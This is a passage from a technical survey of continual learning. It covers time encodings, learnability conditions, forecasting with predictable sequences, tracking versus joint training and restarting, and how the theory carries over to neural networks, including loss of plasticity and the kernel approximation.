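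The time encoding also helped the networks learn the pattern. It consisted of 25 pairs of sines and cosines with periods of 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 50 steps, and one pair matched the true cycle of 40 steps used in each of these experiments. The encoding that Transformers use for word positions, in which most components change very slowly, performed poorly on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, feeding time in with the image instead of after the convolutional layers raised the risk by almost 0.2.

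Bai, Shuai and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective Learning in Retrospect*, compared ways of encoding time on two kinds of stream. One stream alternated between two tasks every 10 steps. In the other, the inputs and the decision boundary moved steadily, so every step brought a new task. Sines and cosines worked best on the alternating stream, while powers of time ($t,t^2,t^3,\dots$) worked best on the steady trend but failed on the alternating stream. A learner can extrapolate to tasks it has never seen, but only if its encoding suits the pattern.

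The same study found that the method tolerates irregular sampling, with several examples at some steps and none at others. Storing data had a larger effect. The network reached the optimal risk on the alternating stream after about 250 examples when it trained repeatedly on stored data, but it needed nearly ten times as many when it trained on each example only once, as many continual learners must.

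*Optimal Control of the Future via Prospective Learning with Control* (Bai, Acharyya and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to learners whose actions affect what happens next. The agent moves along a track of seven cells, where a reward appears alternately in two places and then decays. To do well, it must leave one place before the reward there has run out. Standard reinforcement-learning algorithms never reached the optimal policy without time as an input. They reached it when time was added as an input, but needed orders of magnitude more steps than the new method, which plans several moves ahead using learned predictions of reward. The environment is deterministic and periodic, so the experiment does not test forecasting under uncertainty.

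### Which data processes allow learning at all

The consistency theorem builds on more general work by Hanneke (2017), who asked in *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible* which input processes allow at least one learner to succeed. The labels follow a fixed but arbitrary function, $y_t=f^*(x_t)$, and success means that the average future loss goes to zero for every such function. If the labels stop after a training period, this is possible exactly when, for any sequence of ever smaller regions that shrinks to nothing, the long-run share of inputs that fall in the region also shrinks to zero. All stationary processes satisfy this condition, and so do many that are not stationary.

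Hanneke constructed a single learner that succeeds on every process satisfying the condition, provided the learner can keep adjusting to new unlabelled inputs. No learner that fixes its predictor after training can do this. No statistical test can reliably determine from the data whether the condition holds, so it has to be assumed.

An online learner, which sees the correct label after each prediction, can succeed on more processes. *Universal Online Learning* (Blanchard, 2022) proved that it needs only that the number of cells visited in $T$ steps grow more slowly than $T$, however we divide the input space into countably many cells. Suppose the input changes to a new value at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. A million steps then contain only 20 different values, so a learner that memorises their labels makes at most 20 mistakes. Without labels after training, it could not learn the labels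 of the later values. The paper also gives a learner that succeeds whenever any online learner can. It copies the label of the nearest past example, but discards an example after using it twice. Ordinary nearest-neighbour prediction can fail because it may rely on the same misleading example repeatedly.

Feedback matters too. In a contextual bandit, the learner sees only the reward for the action it chose. *Adversarial Rewards in Universal Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2023) shows that if the rewards are adversarial, in general no single learner succeeds in every case where success is possible.

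Hanneke's theory excludes drifting targets, but we can turn a drifting rule into a fixed function by making time part of the input. If we partition the inputs $(x_t,t)$ by time, each step enters a new cell, which violates both Hanneke's condition and Blanchard's. No learner could handle every function of time, because these include rules chosen by a separate coin flip at each step, which nobody can forecast. A learner that uses time must therefore restrict the patterns it considers, for example by replacing $t$ with its position in a 40-step cycle. Time then has only 40 values, and the input satisfies both conditions if the $x_t$ are i.i.d.

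### Predictable sequences

Online learning offers a way to use forecasts without trusting them completely. Rakhlin and Sridharan (2012), in *Online Learning with Predictable Sequences*, describe the data as a predictable process plus adversarial noise. Before each step the learner forms a forecast $M_t$ of the next gradient $g_t$. In its simplest form, their algorithm keeps a second set of parameters $w_t$ and updates

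$$w_{t+1}=\Pi(w_t-\gamma g_t),\qquad \theta_{t+1}=\Pi(w_{t+1}-\gamma M_{t+1}),$$

where $\Pi$ returns the nearest allowed point. It takes a normal gradient step and then another in the direction of the forecast, as if the forecast were already true. If no allowed point is further than $r$ from the start, static regret is at most

$$\frac{r^2}{2\gamma}+\frac\gamma2\sum_{t=1}^T\lVert g_t-M_t\rVert^2,$$

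which is $r$ times the square root of the summed squared forecast errors for the best $\gamma$. *Optimization, Learning, and Games with Predictable Sequences* (2013) states this optimised form too.

Let the loss alternate between $\theta$ and $-\theta$ on the interval from $-1$ to 1 for a million steps, starting from 0:

| Forecast | Typical error | Bound on static regret |
|---|---|---|
| None ($M_t=0$) | 1 | 1,000 |
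| Average of past gradients | about 1 | about 1,000 |
| Last gradient | 2 | 2,000 |
| Gradient two steps back | 0 | 1.4 |

Forecasting the last gradient is equivalent to copying the last rule, and it is again worse than no forecast. However, even a forecast that is always wrong at most doubles the worst-case bound. Rakhlin and Sridharan also show how to choose among several forecasting rules while learning, so the learner need not know the right forecast in advance. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) notes that another online learner can produce the forecasts.

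A learner that stays at 0 already has no static regret here, but forecasting can also stop dynamic regret from growing. With $\gamma=2$ and the gradient from two steps back, the learner is at the best point at every step from the third onwards and so adds no further dynamic regret, although the theorem does not guarantee this.

### Steady drift and random walks

Forecasting helps most when the target moves steadily. In the earlier tracking example, the target moved by 0.01 per step in a constant direction, the noise had variance 1, and the best constant step size gave a squared error of 0.057. A learner that fits a straight line to the last $n$ observations has no lag, and its expected squared error for the next position is about $4/n$. This is 0.004 with 1,000 observations, and it goes to zero as $n$ grows. With the same 1,000 observations, the expected squared error for the position 1,000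 steps ahead is about 0.028. But if the target stops just after the fit, the forecast for 1,000 steps later is wrong by 10 units.

If the target follows a random walk with steps of the same size, its direction is unpredictable. The best forecast for any future time is the current position, so forecasting and tracking give the same answer. For Gaussian steps and noise, constant-step SGD with a step size of about 0.01 is equivalent after start-up to the Kalman filter, the standard method for such problems, and its error of about 0.010 is the lowest possible. Extrapolating from past movement increases the error. If a learner knows the current position exactly and predicts that the target's net movement over the last 1,000 steps will repeat over the next 1,000, its expected squared error is 0.2, compared with 0.1 if it predicts no movement.

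The infinite-horizon criterion is no use here because the squared error of any forecast grows without limit as we look further ahead, so its long-run average is infinite for every learner.

### Convergence in the limit and finite-sample rates

Most of these guarantees concern the limit of unlimited data. The rate in De Silva and colleagues' main theorem depends on how quickly past losses come to resemble future ones. The theorem assumes that this happens, but not at any particular speed.

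| Setting | In the limit | After finitely many steps |
|---|---|---|
| Independent data with a bounded period | Reaches the Bayes risk | Sample size at most proportional to the period |
| Finite family of general processes | Reaches the Bayes risk | No explicit rate |
| Actions affect future data | Reaches the Bayes risk | Open, according to Bai, Acharyya and colleagues |
| Any fixed function, learnable inputs | Average loss goes to zero | No rate |
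| Predictable gradients | Average static regret goes to zero | Explicit bound from forecast errors |

For periodic data, the learner in effect solves a separate problem for each position in the cycle. De Silva and colleagues' bound has a leading term of

$$\frac{64}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(p\ln C+\ln\frac4\delta\Big)$$

examples to come within $2\varepsilon$ of the best periodic sequence, where $p$ is the period and $C$ measures the size of the class used at each position. For $p=20$, a thousand predictors, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, that is about 900,000 examples. The network that Bai, Shuai and colleagues trained on a stream with this period needed about 250.

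The benefit of using time to predict the target can be calculated exactly in a simple case. Suppose two equally common classes have Gaussian inputs with means $-1$ and 1 and variance 1, and both means are 2 higher at every other step. The best predictor that ignores time has an error of 26%. A learner that fits separate thresholds for odd and even times has an expected error of 17.0% after only 20 examples, compared with a Bayes risk of 15.9%. But this learner knows the period, and no comparable rate is known for a general process whose pattern the learner must discover.

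## Whether continual learning should be defined as tracking

Tracking and forecasting aim at good performance now or later, while bounds on forgetting concern what a learner can still do on old tasks. These aims can conflict, so researchers disagree about which of them should define continual learning. *Continual Learning* (2023), a position paper that grew out of a seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, suggests that it may be more insightful to think of continual learning as "tracking a time-varying target" than to ask whether it converges. The argument for this view has three premises:

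1. The world keeps changing, so the best parameters keep moving.
2. We should judge the learner by how well it does on the next data.
3. Memory and computation are limited.

The learner should therefore follow the current target and keep only what will help with future data. With unlimited resources, it could remember everything and still adapt by retraining on its whole history after every example, as Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023) point out in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*.

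### Recurring tasks and stable knowledge

The case for tracking is strongest when changes are irreversible, because old data then lose their value. In many streams, however, old tasks come back. Suppose the loss is $\frac12(\theta-y)^2$ and $y$ switches between 0 and 1 every $N$ steps, without noise. Joint training finds the best single answer for all past data, which is 0.5. A tracker takes SGD steps of size 0.1 towards the current value. Another learner stores both answers and uses whichever fitted the last observation. The table gives their average loss per step in the long run:

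| Steps per task | Joint training | Tracker | Two stored answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.125 | 0.127 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.125 | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.125 | 0.0026 | 0.0005 |

The tracker beats joint training once tasks last longer than about ten steps, but storing both answers is better still. Retention helps here even though we count only the current loss, because it shortens the recovery after each switch. But the learner must recognise which task has returned.

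Some knowledge never goes out of date. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) argues that learning about the stationary aspects of the world should converge, and that a learner should put as much of its knowledge as possible into this category. The learner should then learn at several speeds, slowly for stable aspects and quickly for new or changing ones.

### Tracking in a world that does not change

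*The Barbados 2018 List of Open Issues in Continual Learning* (2018) notes that a fixed world can appear non-stationary to an agent with limited resources if the world is too large for the agent to represent. Sutton, Koop and Silver (2007), in *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments*, showed that tracking can beat any converging algorithm even on a stationary problem.

*Investigating Experience* (Koop, 2008) describes their simplest example in detail. An agent wanders at random among twenty positions, ten black in a row and ten white in a row. At each step it either moves to a neighbouring position or looks at the colour of its current one. Before each look, it predicts the probability of black, using a model with one adjustable parameter and no inputs. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour it then sees.

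Half the positions are black, so the best fixed prediction is 50%, which has a loss of $\ln 2\approx0.69$. A tracker with a large step size moves its prediction towards the colour it has just seen. The agent usually stays in one region for a while, so this prediction is much better. Koop ran each setting 30 times for 200,000 steps and measured the loss over the second half:

| Probability of looking | Best fixed prediction | Best tracker | Fixed rule that uses the last colour |
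|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.39 |

The last column is a calculation, not one of Koop's results, and assumes that the positions form a ring. It gives the loss of a rule that takes the last colour as an input and predicts, with the appropriate probability, that the next look will show the same colour. This rule never changes after training, yet it does at least as well as the tracker, whose parameter was in effect a memory of the last colour.

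The result of Sutton and colleagues therefore depends on what the model receives as input. If the model can use the relevant part of the recent past, a converged solution can match the tracker, just as adding time as an input turned a flipping rule into a fixed one. In larger problems, we may not know which parts of the past are relevant, or there may be too many to include. Adapting the parameters quickly is then a substitute that takes little compute.

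Their larger example is the board game Go on a five-by-five board. Both players estimated the chance of winning by adding up weights for small patterns of stones. The converging player learned its weights from 250,000 games against itself, then kept them fixed. The tracking player began each game with small random weights and, before every move, trained on 10,000 simulated games that started from the current position. The tracking player won 62.5% of 200 games when the patterns covered single points and 86.5% when they covered up to three by three points. It used less than half the converging player's computing time.

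Tracking works here because a move that is good in general may be wrong in a particular game. Koop shows a position in which playing in the centre, usually the best move, loses the game, while playing in a corner wins it. However, the tracking player trained on possible continuations of the current game, not on recent data, so the experiment is better evidence for specialising to the present situation than for following a drifting target.

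Koop also reports results by Silver that favour combining long-term and short-term weights. Against the weakest setting of the program GnuGo, a player with only long-term weights won 5% of its games, one with only short-term weights won 18%, and one with both won 32%. Knowledge that stays fixed can therefore add a lot even when tracking beats convergence.

### Judging a learner without a target

Defining continual learning as tracking requires us to specify the target. In the earlier two-state chain, the same learner looked excellent or poor depending on how we defined the target. Kumar and colleagues note that continual learning may have no natural fixed target. They also warn that knowing a target can let an agent perform better than any real learner could.

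Their own objective contains no target. It asks for the highest average reward over an unlimited future, given a limit on computation at each step:

$$\max_\pi\ \liminf_{T\to\infty}\ \mathbb E_\pi\Big[\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}R_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to a limit on computation.}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's way of choosing actions and $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$. The limit inferior is the counterpart of the limsup in prospective risk, but it takes the lowest limiting value instead of the highest. In supervised learning, an action is a prediction, and the reward can be its accuracy or the log of the probability it gave to the correct label.

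Under this objective, remembering something is useful only if it improves later decisions. Forgetting does no harm if the information never recurs, and little harm if the agent can relearn it quickly. Kumar and colleagues compare this to a software engineer who has forgotten a programming language but can relearn it for a year-long project. Predicting changes also helps the agent decide which skills to keep.

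In one of their examples, electricity prices follow a different pattern in each of two seasons. A large model can learn both patterns and then stop learning, but a small model that can hold only one has to relearn the right pattern every season. Whether a learner should converge or keep adapting can therefore depend on its capacity, even when the environment is the same.

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the objective, an average over an infinite future, ignores performance over any finite period, so an agent that performs terribly for its first 10,000 steps can score as highly as one that performs well from the start. They suspect this matters less when the agent has to keep learning, because slow learning then lowers the average permanently.

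### When old abilities must remain

Some applications need a learner to keep abilities that the next data do not require. Suppose a company updates a language model on legal texts this month and medical texts next month, while its users ask about both all the time. We can still judge the model by how well it answers the next request, but the relevant distribution is that of the users' questions, so tracking the training stream would be a mistake.

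Average future error can give too little weight to rare but critical abilities. If an emergency procedure is needed once in 100,000 steps and a failure counts as one ordinary error, forgetting the procedure raises the average error by only 0.00001. If a failure counts as 10,000 ordinary errors, the increase is 0.1, and keeping the ability becomes worthwhile. An average over future performance can reward retention only if the loss reflects how much a failure matters and the situation will recur. To guarantee that the ability is kept in case the situation recurs, we have to add a requirement on old tasks.

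Constant adaptation also makes testing harder. *Continual Learning* notes that trustworthy deployment requires thorough testing beforehand, and that it is unclear how this would work for a model that keeps changing afterwards. A test of old abilities covers only the version tested.

### What limited resources imply

Limited memory is one reason for a learner to forget. Chen and colleagues proved that doing well on every past task after a single pass can require about as much memory as storing a training set for each task. But we can't infer from a memory limit how quickly a learner should adapt.

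Kumar and colleagues study this question with a learner that estimates a fluctuating quantity from noisy observations and must round its estimate to fit a limited memory. They divide its error into forgetting, which is useful information that the learner discards and later observations do not replace, and implasticity, which is useful information in new data that it fails to take in. Over most of the range, a larger step size increases forgetting and reduces implasticity. In their model, which treats rounding as random noise, a smaller memory increases the error but does not change the best step size, so having less memory is not always a reason to adapt faster.

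Defining a problem by the size of the learner may also seem arbitrary, since a larger model could make the problem disappear. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) objects that explicit limits on an agent's capacity can be ad hoc and may restrict the benefits of larger models. It instead treats the agent as part of its environment, which constrains the agent whatever its capacity. It proposes an objective, interactivity, that measures an agent's ability to keep adapting its behaviour by learning new predictions. Continued adaptation is then itself the goal, whereas under average reward an agent adapts only if doing so improves its performance.

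### Joint training and restarting

Lanzillota and colleagues turn Kumar and colleagues' objective into a measurable quantity, the average lifelong error (ALE):

$$\mathrm{ALE}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\mathbb E\big[\ell(\theta_t,z_{t+1})\big].$$

If continual learning is defined as tracking, a learner is scored by its average loss on the next example, measured before the learner trains on that example. Subtracting the lowest possible expected loss at each step gives the average dynamic regret. A learner that can still do every old task scores no better than one that has forgotten them all, unless the old knowledge improves its current predictions.

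They use the ALE to compare two extremes, joint training and restarting. Joint training minimises the average loss over all tasks so far, as if the learner had an unlimited replay memory. Restarting resets the parameters at every task boundary and trains only on the current task. Both use the same number of updates and the same amount of data per update, but the comparison does not account for the extra memory that joint training needs.

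The transfer efficiency is the ALE of restarting minus that of joint training, so it is positive when joint training is better. It depends on two quantities:

- **Instability**, $I$, is how much worse joint training does on the current task than restarting after both have converged. It is positive when old tasks pull the joint solution away from the best answer for the current one.
- **Transient error**, $\delta$, is how much higher a learner's average loss during a task is than the loss it eventually reaches. It measures the cost of getting there.

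By definition,

$$\text{transfer efficiency}=-I+\delta_{\text{restart}}-\delta_{\text{joint}}.$$

Suppose the total excess loss on the way to convergence is 300 for restarting and 50 for joint training, and the instability is 0.1. If a task lasts 1,000 steps, joint training has 0.25 less loss per step from convergence but 0.1 more from instability, so it is better by 0.15. If a task lasts 10,000 steps, the reduction from convergence is only 0.025, so joint training is worse by 0.075. The two are equal at 250/0.1 = 2,500 steps, which Lanzillota and colleagues call the critical task duration. Such a threshold exists whenever average instability is positive and the total excess loss within a task grows more slowly than the task's length. If instability is zero or negative, joint training need not fall behind, however long the tasks are.

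### Results on images and robots

Lanzillota and colleagues tested both methods on three sequences. CLEAR contains ten classes of photographs whose appearance changes gradually from 2004 to 2014. MD5 consists of five unrelated image-classification datasets, one after the other. MT10 is a set of ten simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as closing a drawer, and they ordered these from easy to hard. The table gives average accuracy over the whole run for the image sequences and average success rate for the robot:

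| Sequence | Steps per task | Restarting | Joint training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR | 3,000 | 0.465 | 0.681 | +0.216 |
| MD5 | 3,000 | 0.470 | 0.430 | −0.040 |
| MT10 | 500 | 0.514 | 0.274 | −0.240 |

Old data helped greatly when the tasks were similar and hurt when they conflicted. The MT10 result is less certain than it looks, because the reported spreads for restarting (±0.318) and joint training (±0.353) are both larger than the difference between the two methods, although the paper gives an uncertainty of only ±0.03 for that difference.

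They also controlled the amount of conflict directly on CIFAR-10, by scrambling a patch of pixels differently for each task in one series and reassigning some of the labels in another. Larger changes lowered the transfer efficiency by about the same amount at every task length, as the formula predicts if only instability changes.

For CLEAR, they then varied the task length:

| Steps per task | Restarting | Joint training | Difference | Measured instability |
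|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.465 | 0.681 | 0.216 | −0.066 |
| 6,000 | 0.562 | 0.713 | 0.151 | −0.011 |
| 9,000 | 0.610 | 0.720 | 0.11 | −0.003 |
| 12,000 | 0.641 | 0.732 | 0.10 | −0.0006 |

The advantage of joint training shrinks because the restarted network has more time to catch up. Measured instability approaches zero, so the theory predicts that the advantage will shrink toward zero without turning negative. In that case, CLEAR has no critical task duration. On MD5 and MT10, joint training was already behind at the durations tested, so the critical duration must be shorter than those.

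On CLEAR, quadrupling the task length reduced the difference from 0.216 to only 0.10. It would have fallen to 0.054 if it were inversely proportional to task length, as Lanzillota and colleagues describe it. The restarted network's total transient error, measured in accuracy multiplied by steps, was still growing, from about 680 at 3,000 steps to about 1,780 at 12,000. The tasks were therefore too short for the inverse relationship to hold, although the general theorem allows such growth.

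None of these experiments tests tracking in the usual sense, because the learner restarts when the task changes instead of keeping its parameters. Keeping them leaves the instability at zero and usually gives a better starting point if the target has moved only a little. Lanzillota and colleagues leave a comparison with this simpler method on practical benchmarks to future work. Their experiments show when old data help or hurt, but not how a good tracker would compare with joint training. Restarting has one advantage over tracking for neural networks, which can lose their ability to learn after long training.

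### How fast the environment expands

Lanzillota and colleagues calculate instability exactly for quadratic losses and find two parts. One is bias, which arises because the joint solution is a compromise between tasks. The other is extra gradient noise from mixing tasks that disagree. This noise is proportional to the step size divided by the batch size.

Their growth-rate theorem describes what happens after many tasks. Let the squared distance of task $k$'s best parameters from the origin grow in expectation like $\psi(k)$. If each task lasts $N$ steps, the errors are of the following orders, where the last column is only an upper bound:

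| Movement of the target | $\psi(k)$ | Instability | Transient error, restarting | Transient error, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays within a bounded region | $1$ | $1$ | $1/N$ | $1/k^2$ |
| Random walk | $k$ | $k$ | $k/N$ | $1$ |
| Steady drift | $k^2$ | $k^2$ | $k^2/N$ | $k$ |

Joint training's instability and the restarting learner's transient error grow at the same rate. The instability grows because the average of all past targets falls further behind the current target, and the transient error grows because the target moves further from the origin, where the restarting learner begins. For large $k$, joint training is better if its instability is the smaller of the two, so short tasks favour joint training.

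A one-dimensional random walk makes this concrete. Let each task move the target by a random amount with variance 1, let the curvature be 1, and ignore gradient noise. After $k$ tasks, the average of all past targets has an expected squared distance of about $k/3$ from the current one, so joint training has an excess loss of $k/6$. A restarted learner begins at an expected squared distance of $k$ and accumulates a total excess loss of about $k/(4\gamma)$ on its way to the target. The two are equal when a task lasts

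$$N=\frac{k/(4\gamma)}{k/6}=\frac{3}{2\gamma}$$

steps, or 150 steps for $\gamma=0.01$. This agrees with the paper's formula, in which the size of the drift also cancels out.

The threshold is this high because restarting from the origin works so poorly. A learner that keeps its parameters outperforms the joint solution by the hundredth task even when tasks last only about two steps, and the same is true for steady drift. So when the target keeps moving away from where it started, an ordinary tracker performs much better against joint training than the restarted learner does.

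### Predictive continual learning

Any choice of training data involves an assumption about future tasks. Joint training assumes that they will resemble past tasks as a whole, while training only on the current task assumes that earlier tasks offer no further guidance. Lanzillota and colleagues argue that most methods against forgetting approximate joint training and so share its assumption.

Predictive Continual Learning is a proposal to make the assumption explicit. The learner uses its history to predict a distribution of data, then minimises the expected loss under that distribution. This applies the idea of predictable sequences to whole tasks. The prediction could come from a fixed rule or from a model that the learner improves over time.

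Their only worked example is the Window algorithm, which trains on a mixture of the last $W$ tasks and carries its parameters over from one task to the next. With $W=1$ it is a plain tracker, and as $W$ grows it approaches joint training. According to their analysis, the best window after many tasks is unlimited if the targets stay within a bounded region, one task if they drift steadily, and something in between if they follow a random walk.

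In a simulated random walk, the best window according to their formula depended strongly on task length:

| Steps per task | Best window, in tasks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 173 |
| 10 | 17 |
| 100 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 1 |

With these windows, the algorithm matched or beat both joint training and a learner that restarts at every task length. But the formula requires knowing how the target moves, and it depends on the step size. On a one-dimensional random walk with Gaussian noise, a plain tracker with the best step size already has the lowest possible error, so a window cannot improve on it.

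The rule for bounded environments also has exceptions. The target that alternates between 0 and 1 stays in a bounded region, yet a tracker beats joint training when each task lasts 100 steps. A bounded region limits how bad the joint solution can get, but the tasks within it can still conflict.

### Which aim suits which environment

Tracking is too narrow to serve as the definition of continual learning, because the best strategy depends on how the data change and on what we want the learner to do:

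| Situation | Suitable aim |
|---|---|
| One answer is right for every task | Converge, using as much past data as possible |
| The target moves irregularly and does not return | Track it, with a step size or window that suits its speed |
| The target moves in a predictable pattern | Forecast it |
| Old tasks return and the learner can recognise them | Keep separate solutions and switch between them |
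| The world is fixed but too large for the model | Combine stable general knowledge with fast adaptation |
| Users may need any old ability at any time | Limit the loss on old tasks directly |

Average future performance can cover all but the last of these, because it favours whichever of convergence, tracking or retention improves later predictions. It is therefore a better general definition than tracking, but it is harder to use because nobody can measure performance on data that have not yet arrived. A learner must rely on assumptions about how the stream will change, and a window or step size that worked well in the past can work poorly when the pattern of change is different.

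## How far the theorems reach neural networks

Most bounds on tracking and forgetting assume a convex loss, and the sharpest tracking bounds also assume a single minimiser and curvature of at least $\mu>0$. Deep networks violate all three conditions. Some violations only make a theorem awkward to apply, but others affect whether the network can keep learning.

### Many minimisers and flat valleys

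A network with just two weights in sequence, $\hat y=abx$, already shows the problem. If the true relation is $y=x$ and the inputs are $\pm1$, the loss is

$$F(a,b)=\tfrac12(ab-1)^2 .$$

Every point on the curve $ab=1$ is a minimiser, so there is no single $\theta^*$ from which to measure tracking error. The loss is constant along the curve, so its curvature in that direction is zero. In larger networks, swapping two hidden units in a layer together with their weights also leaves the output unchanged, so a layer of 256 units has about $10^{507}$ equivalent arrangements.

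Regret avoids this difficulty because it measures loss instead of distance. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition can also replace strong convexity here. This works because $\lVert\nabla F\rVert^2=2(a^2+b^2)F$ and $a^2+b^2$ is at least 2 on the curve. The condition fails at $a=b=0$, where the gradient is zero but the loss is ½.

At a point $(a,b)$ on the curve, the largest curvature is $a^2+b^2$, which is 2 at $(1,1)$ and about 100 at $(10,0.1)$. The two points compute the same function, but gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 converges near $(1,1)$ and moves away from $(10,0.1)$. The right step size therefore depends on where earlier training left the weights, whereas the theorems treat $\mu$ and $L$ as fixed.

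Estimating the curvature during training does not fully solve the problem. Khawand and Colliaux (2026), in *Natural Gradient Descent for Online Continual Learning*, trained image classifiers in a single pass with an optimiser that rescales each step by estimated curvature. Such optimisers rely on a local quadratic approximation, which tends to break down early in training. They argue that a single-pass learner never leaves this early phase. Their optimiser worked best with heavy damping, which in effect adds a constant to the estimated curvature, so the designer supplies the lower bound on curvature that the theorems require of the loss itself.

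### Small changes in the data

When the gradient changes by $s$, the minimiser moves by at most $s/\mu$, but this bound grows without limit as $\mu$ approaches zero. In the earlier loss with two valleys, a tiny change in the tilt can move the global minimiser from one valley to the other.

Gradient descent follows a local minimum, which may move smoothly even when the global one jumps. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, proved a theorem about this. Each small change in the task replaces the loss $f(\theta)$ by $f(W\theta)$, where the matrix $W$ is close to the identity $I$. The loss must be smooth, and strongly convex within the current valley. With exact gradients and small enough steps, the learner converges to the shifted minimum if

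$$\lVert I-W\rVert\le\frac{\rho}{2\rho+\lVert\theta^*\rVert},$$

where $\rho$ is the valley's radius minus an allowance for the learner's remaining error. For $\rho=0.1$ and $\lVert\theta^*\rVert=10$, $W$ may differ from the identity by about 1%. A network with larger weights tolerates less change.

This theorem depends heavily on the form of the change. The lowest value of $f(W\theta)$ equals that of $f$, so every new task can be fitted as well as the last. The bounds on the valley's curvature and radius also weaken with each change. If each change multiplies the bound on curvature by $1.01^{-2}$ and the bound on radius by 0.99, 100 changes reduce them to 14% and 37% of their original values.

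The experiments support the general idea. Liu and Mou gave the MNIST digits new random labels for each task and trained a four-layer network to memorise them. When the labels changed abruptly, training accuracy fell from 100% to chance after 50 tasks. When the researchers blended the old labels into the new ones in steps of 2%, accuracy stayed nearly perfect. Halfway through each blend, all labels are uniform, which may help by erasing the old task. However, gradually mixing in examples of the next task also worked on text, without any such stage.

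### Loss of plasticity

Loss of plasticity, unlike forgetting, is a decline in a network's ability to learn new things after long training. Tracking bounds do not account for it because they assume constant $\mu$ and $\gamma$, so every step removes at least a fixed fraction of the error. If this decline cut the effective $\mu$ to a tenth of its original value, the lag $\Delta/(\gamma\mu)$ would be ten times larger. In the extreme case, a hidden unit outputs zero for every input and receives no gradient, so training cannot change its weights.

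Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, demonstrated the effect systematically. They trained a convolutional network on a sequence of two-class tasks, each using a pair of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The tasks do not get harder, so falling accuracy on new tasks means the network is learning less well. Accuracy reached up to 88% on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, the network was only slightly more accurate than a linear network at some step sizes and less accurate at others.

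In another experiment, an 18-layer network learned CIFAR-100 five classes at a time. It was at first more accurate than a network retrained from scratch on the same classes, but it fell behind after 40 classes and was 5% less accurate once it had all 100. Forgetting could not explain this, because the network kept training on the old classes as new ones were added.

Plasticity can decline even if the environment stays the same. Dohare and colleagues trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk on a floor with constant friction. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the robot failed every episode. The data were still not stationary, because they depended on the robot's behaviour, which changed as it learned.

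Language models provide a cleaner test. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens per turn. After each full cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not in the rotation, and measured how quickly its loss fell. Learning other languages usually helped at first, but every model eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese. The decline began after about

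$$T=1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.8269}$$

turns for a model with $P$ parameters, not counting those that represent individual tokens. This is about 140 turns for the largest model. Extrapolation gives 1.8 trillion tokens for a billion parameters and 9 trillion for seven billion. A tenfold increase in size delays the decline by a factor of only 6.7. The effect was small enough that differences between languages often obscured it.

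The three smaller models trained on a constant mixture of the eight languages also declined eventually. The 27-million-parameter model fell back to its initial Vietnamese score after 475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion when the languages alternated. Gradual change may therefore protect a network from the damage that abrupt changes cause, as Liu and Mou found, but not from the slower decline that comes with long training.

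Nobody has found a single cause of plasticity loss. *FIRE* (2026) lists inactive units, shifts in the inputs to units, less varied internal features and growing weights as possible indicators. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measured weight size, inactive units and attention patterns, and none of them consistently tracked the decline. The 106-million-parameter model kept getting worse while its average weight shrank. Theoretical work on forecasting plasticity loss has begun, for example in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026).

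Dohare and colleagues found that penalising large weights kept the ImageNet network improving for at least 5,000 tasks. Their own method, continual backpropagation, did better by repeatedly resetting a small fraction of little-used units to random weights. In Liu and Mou's tests, the weight penalty worked for an 18-layer network on images but not for the four-layer network or on text.

A weight penalty also biases the solution. Adding $\frac{0.01}{2}\theta^2$ to the loss $\frac12(\theta-100)^2$ moves the minimum from 100 to about 99, and the gap grows if the target keeps moving away from zero. The tracking bounds in the earlier sections assume that plasticity never declines, so they cannot be used to weigh this bias against the plasticity that the penalty preserves.

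### The kernel approximation

If a network is very wide, its parameters may need to move only slightly during training. Its output is then approximately

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla f(x;\theta_0)^\top(\theta-\theta_0),$$

which is linear in $\theta$. The gradient at the starting point $\theta_0$ acts as a fixed list of features, and training with squared loss becomes linear regression. The results on projections and recursive least squares then apply. The kernel $k(x,x')=\nabla f(x;\theta_0)^\top\nabla f(x';\theta_0)$ gives the effect of a training step on $x$ on the output for $x'$.

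Li and Hiratani (2026), in *Implicit Target Shift in Online Learning*, used this approximation to calculate exactly how the order of examples affects the learned predictor. They proved that one pass of SGD starting from zero gives the same predictor as offline regression on altered labels. A new example $x$ with prediction error $e$ shifts the effective label of each earlier example $x_i$ by $-\gamma e\,k(x,x_i)$, where $\gamma$ is the step size. The "target" in the paper's title is a training label, not a moving minimiser.

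Suppose the same input arrives first with label 0 and then with label 1, the kernel value is 1 and the step size is 0.5. SGD's prediction starts at 0, stays there after the first example and ends at 0.5. Offline regression with a weight penalty of 1 gives $(0+1)/3\approx0.33$. The error on the second example is $-1$, so the earlier label shifts from 0 to 0.5. Offline regression on the labels 0.5 and 1 then gives 0.5, the same as SGD. If the examples arrive in the opposite order, SGD's prediction ends at 0.25.

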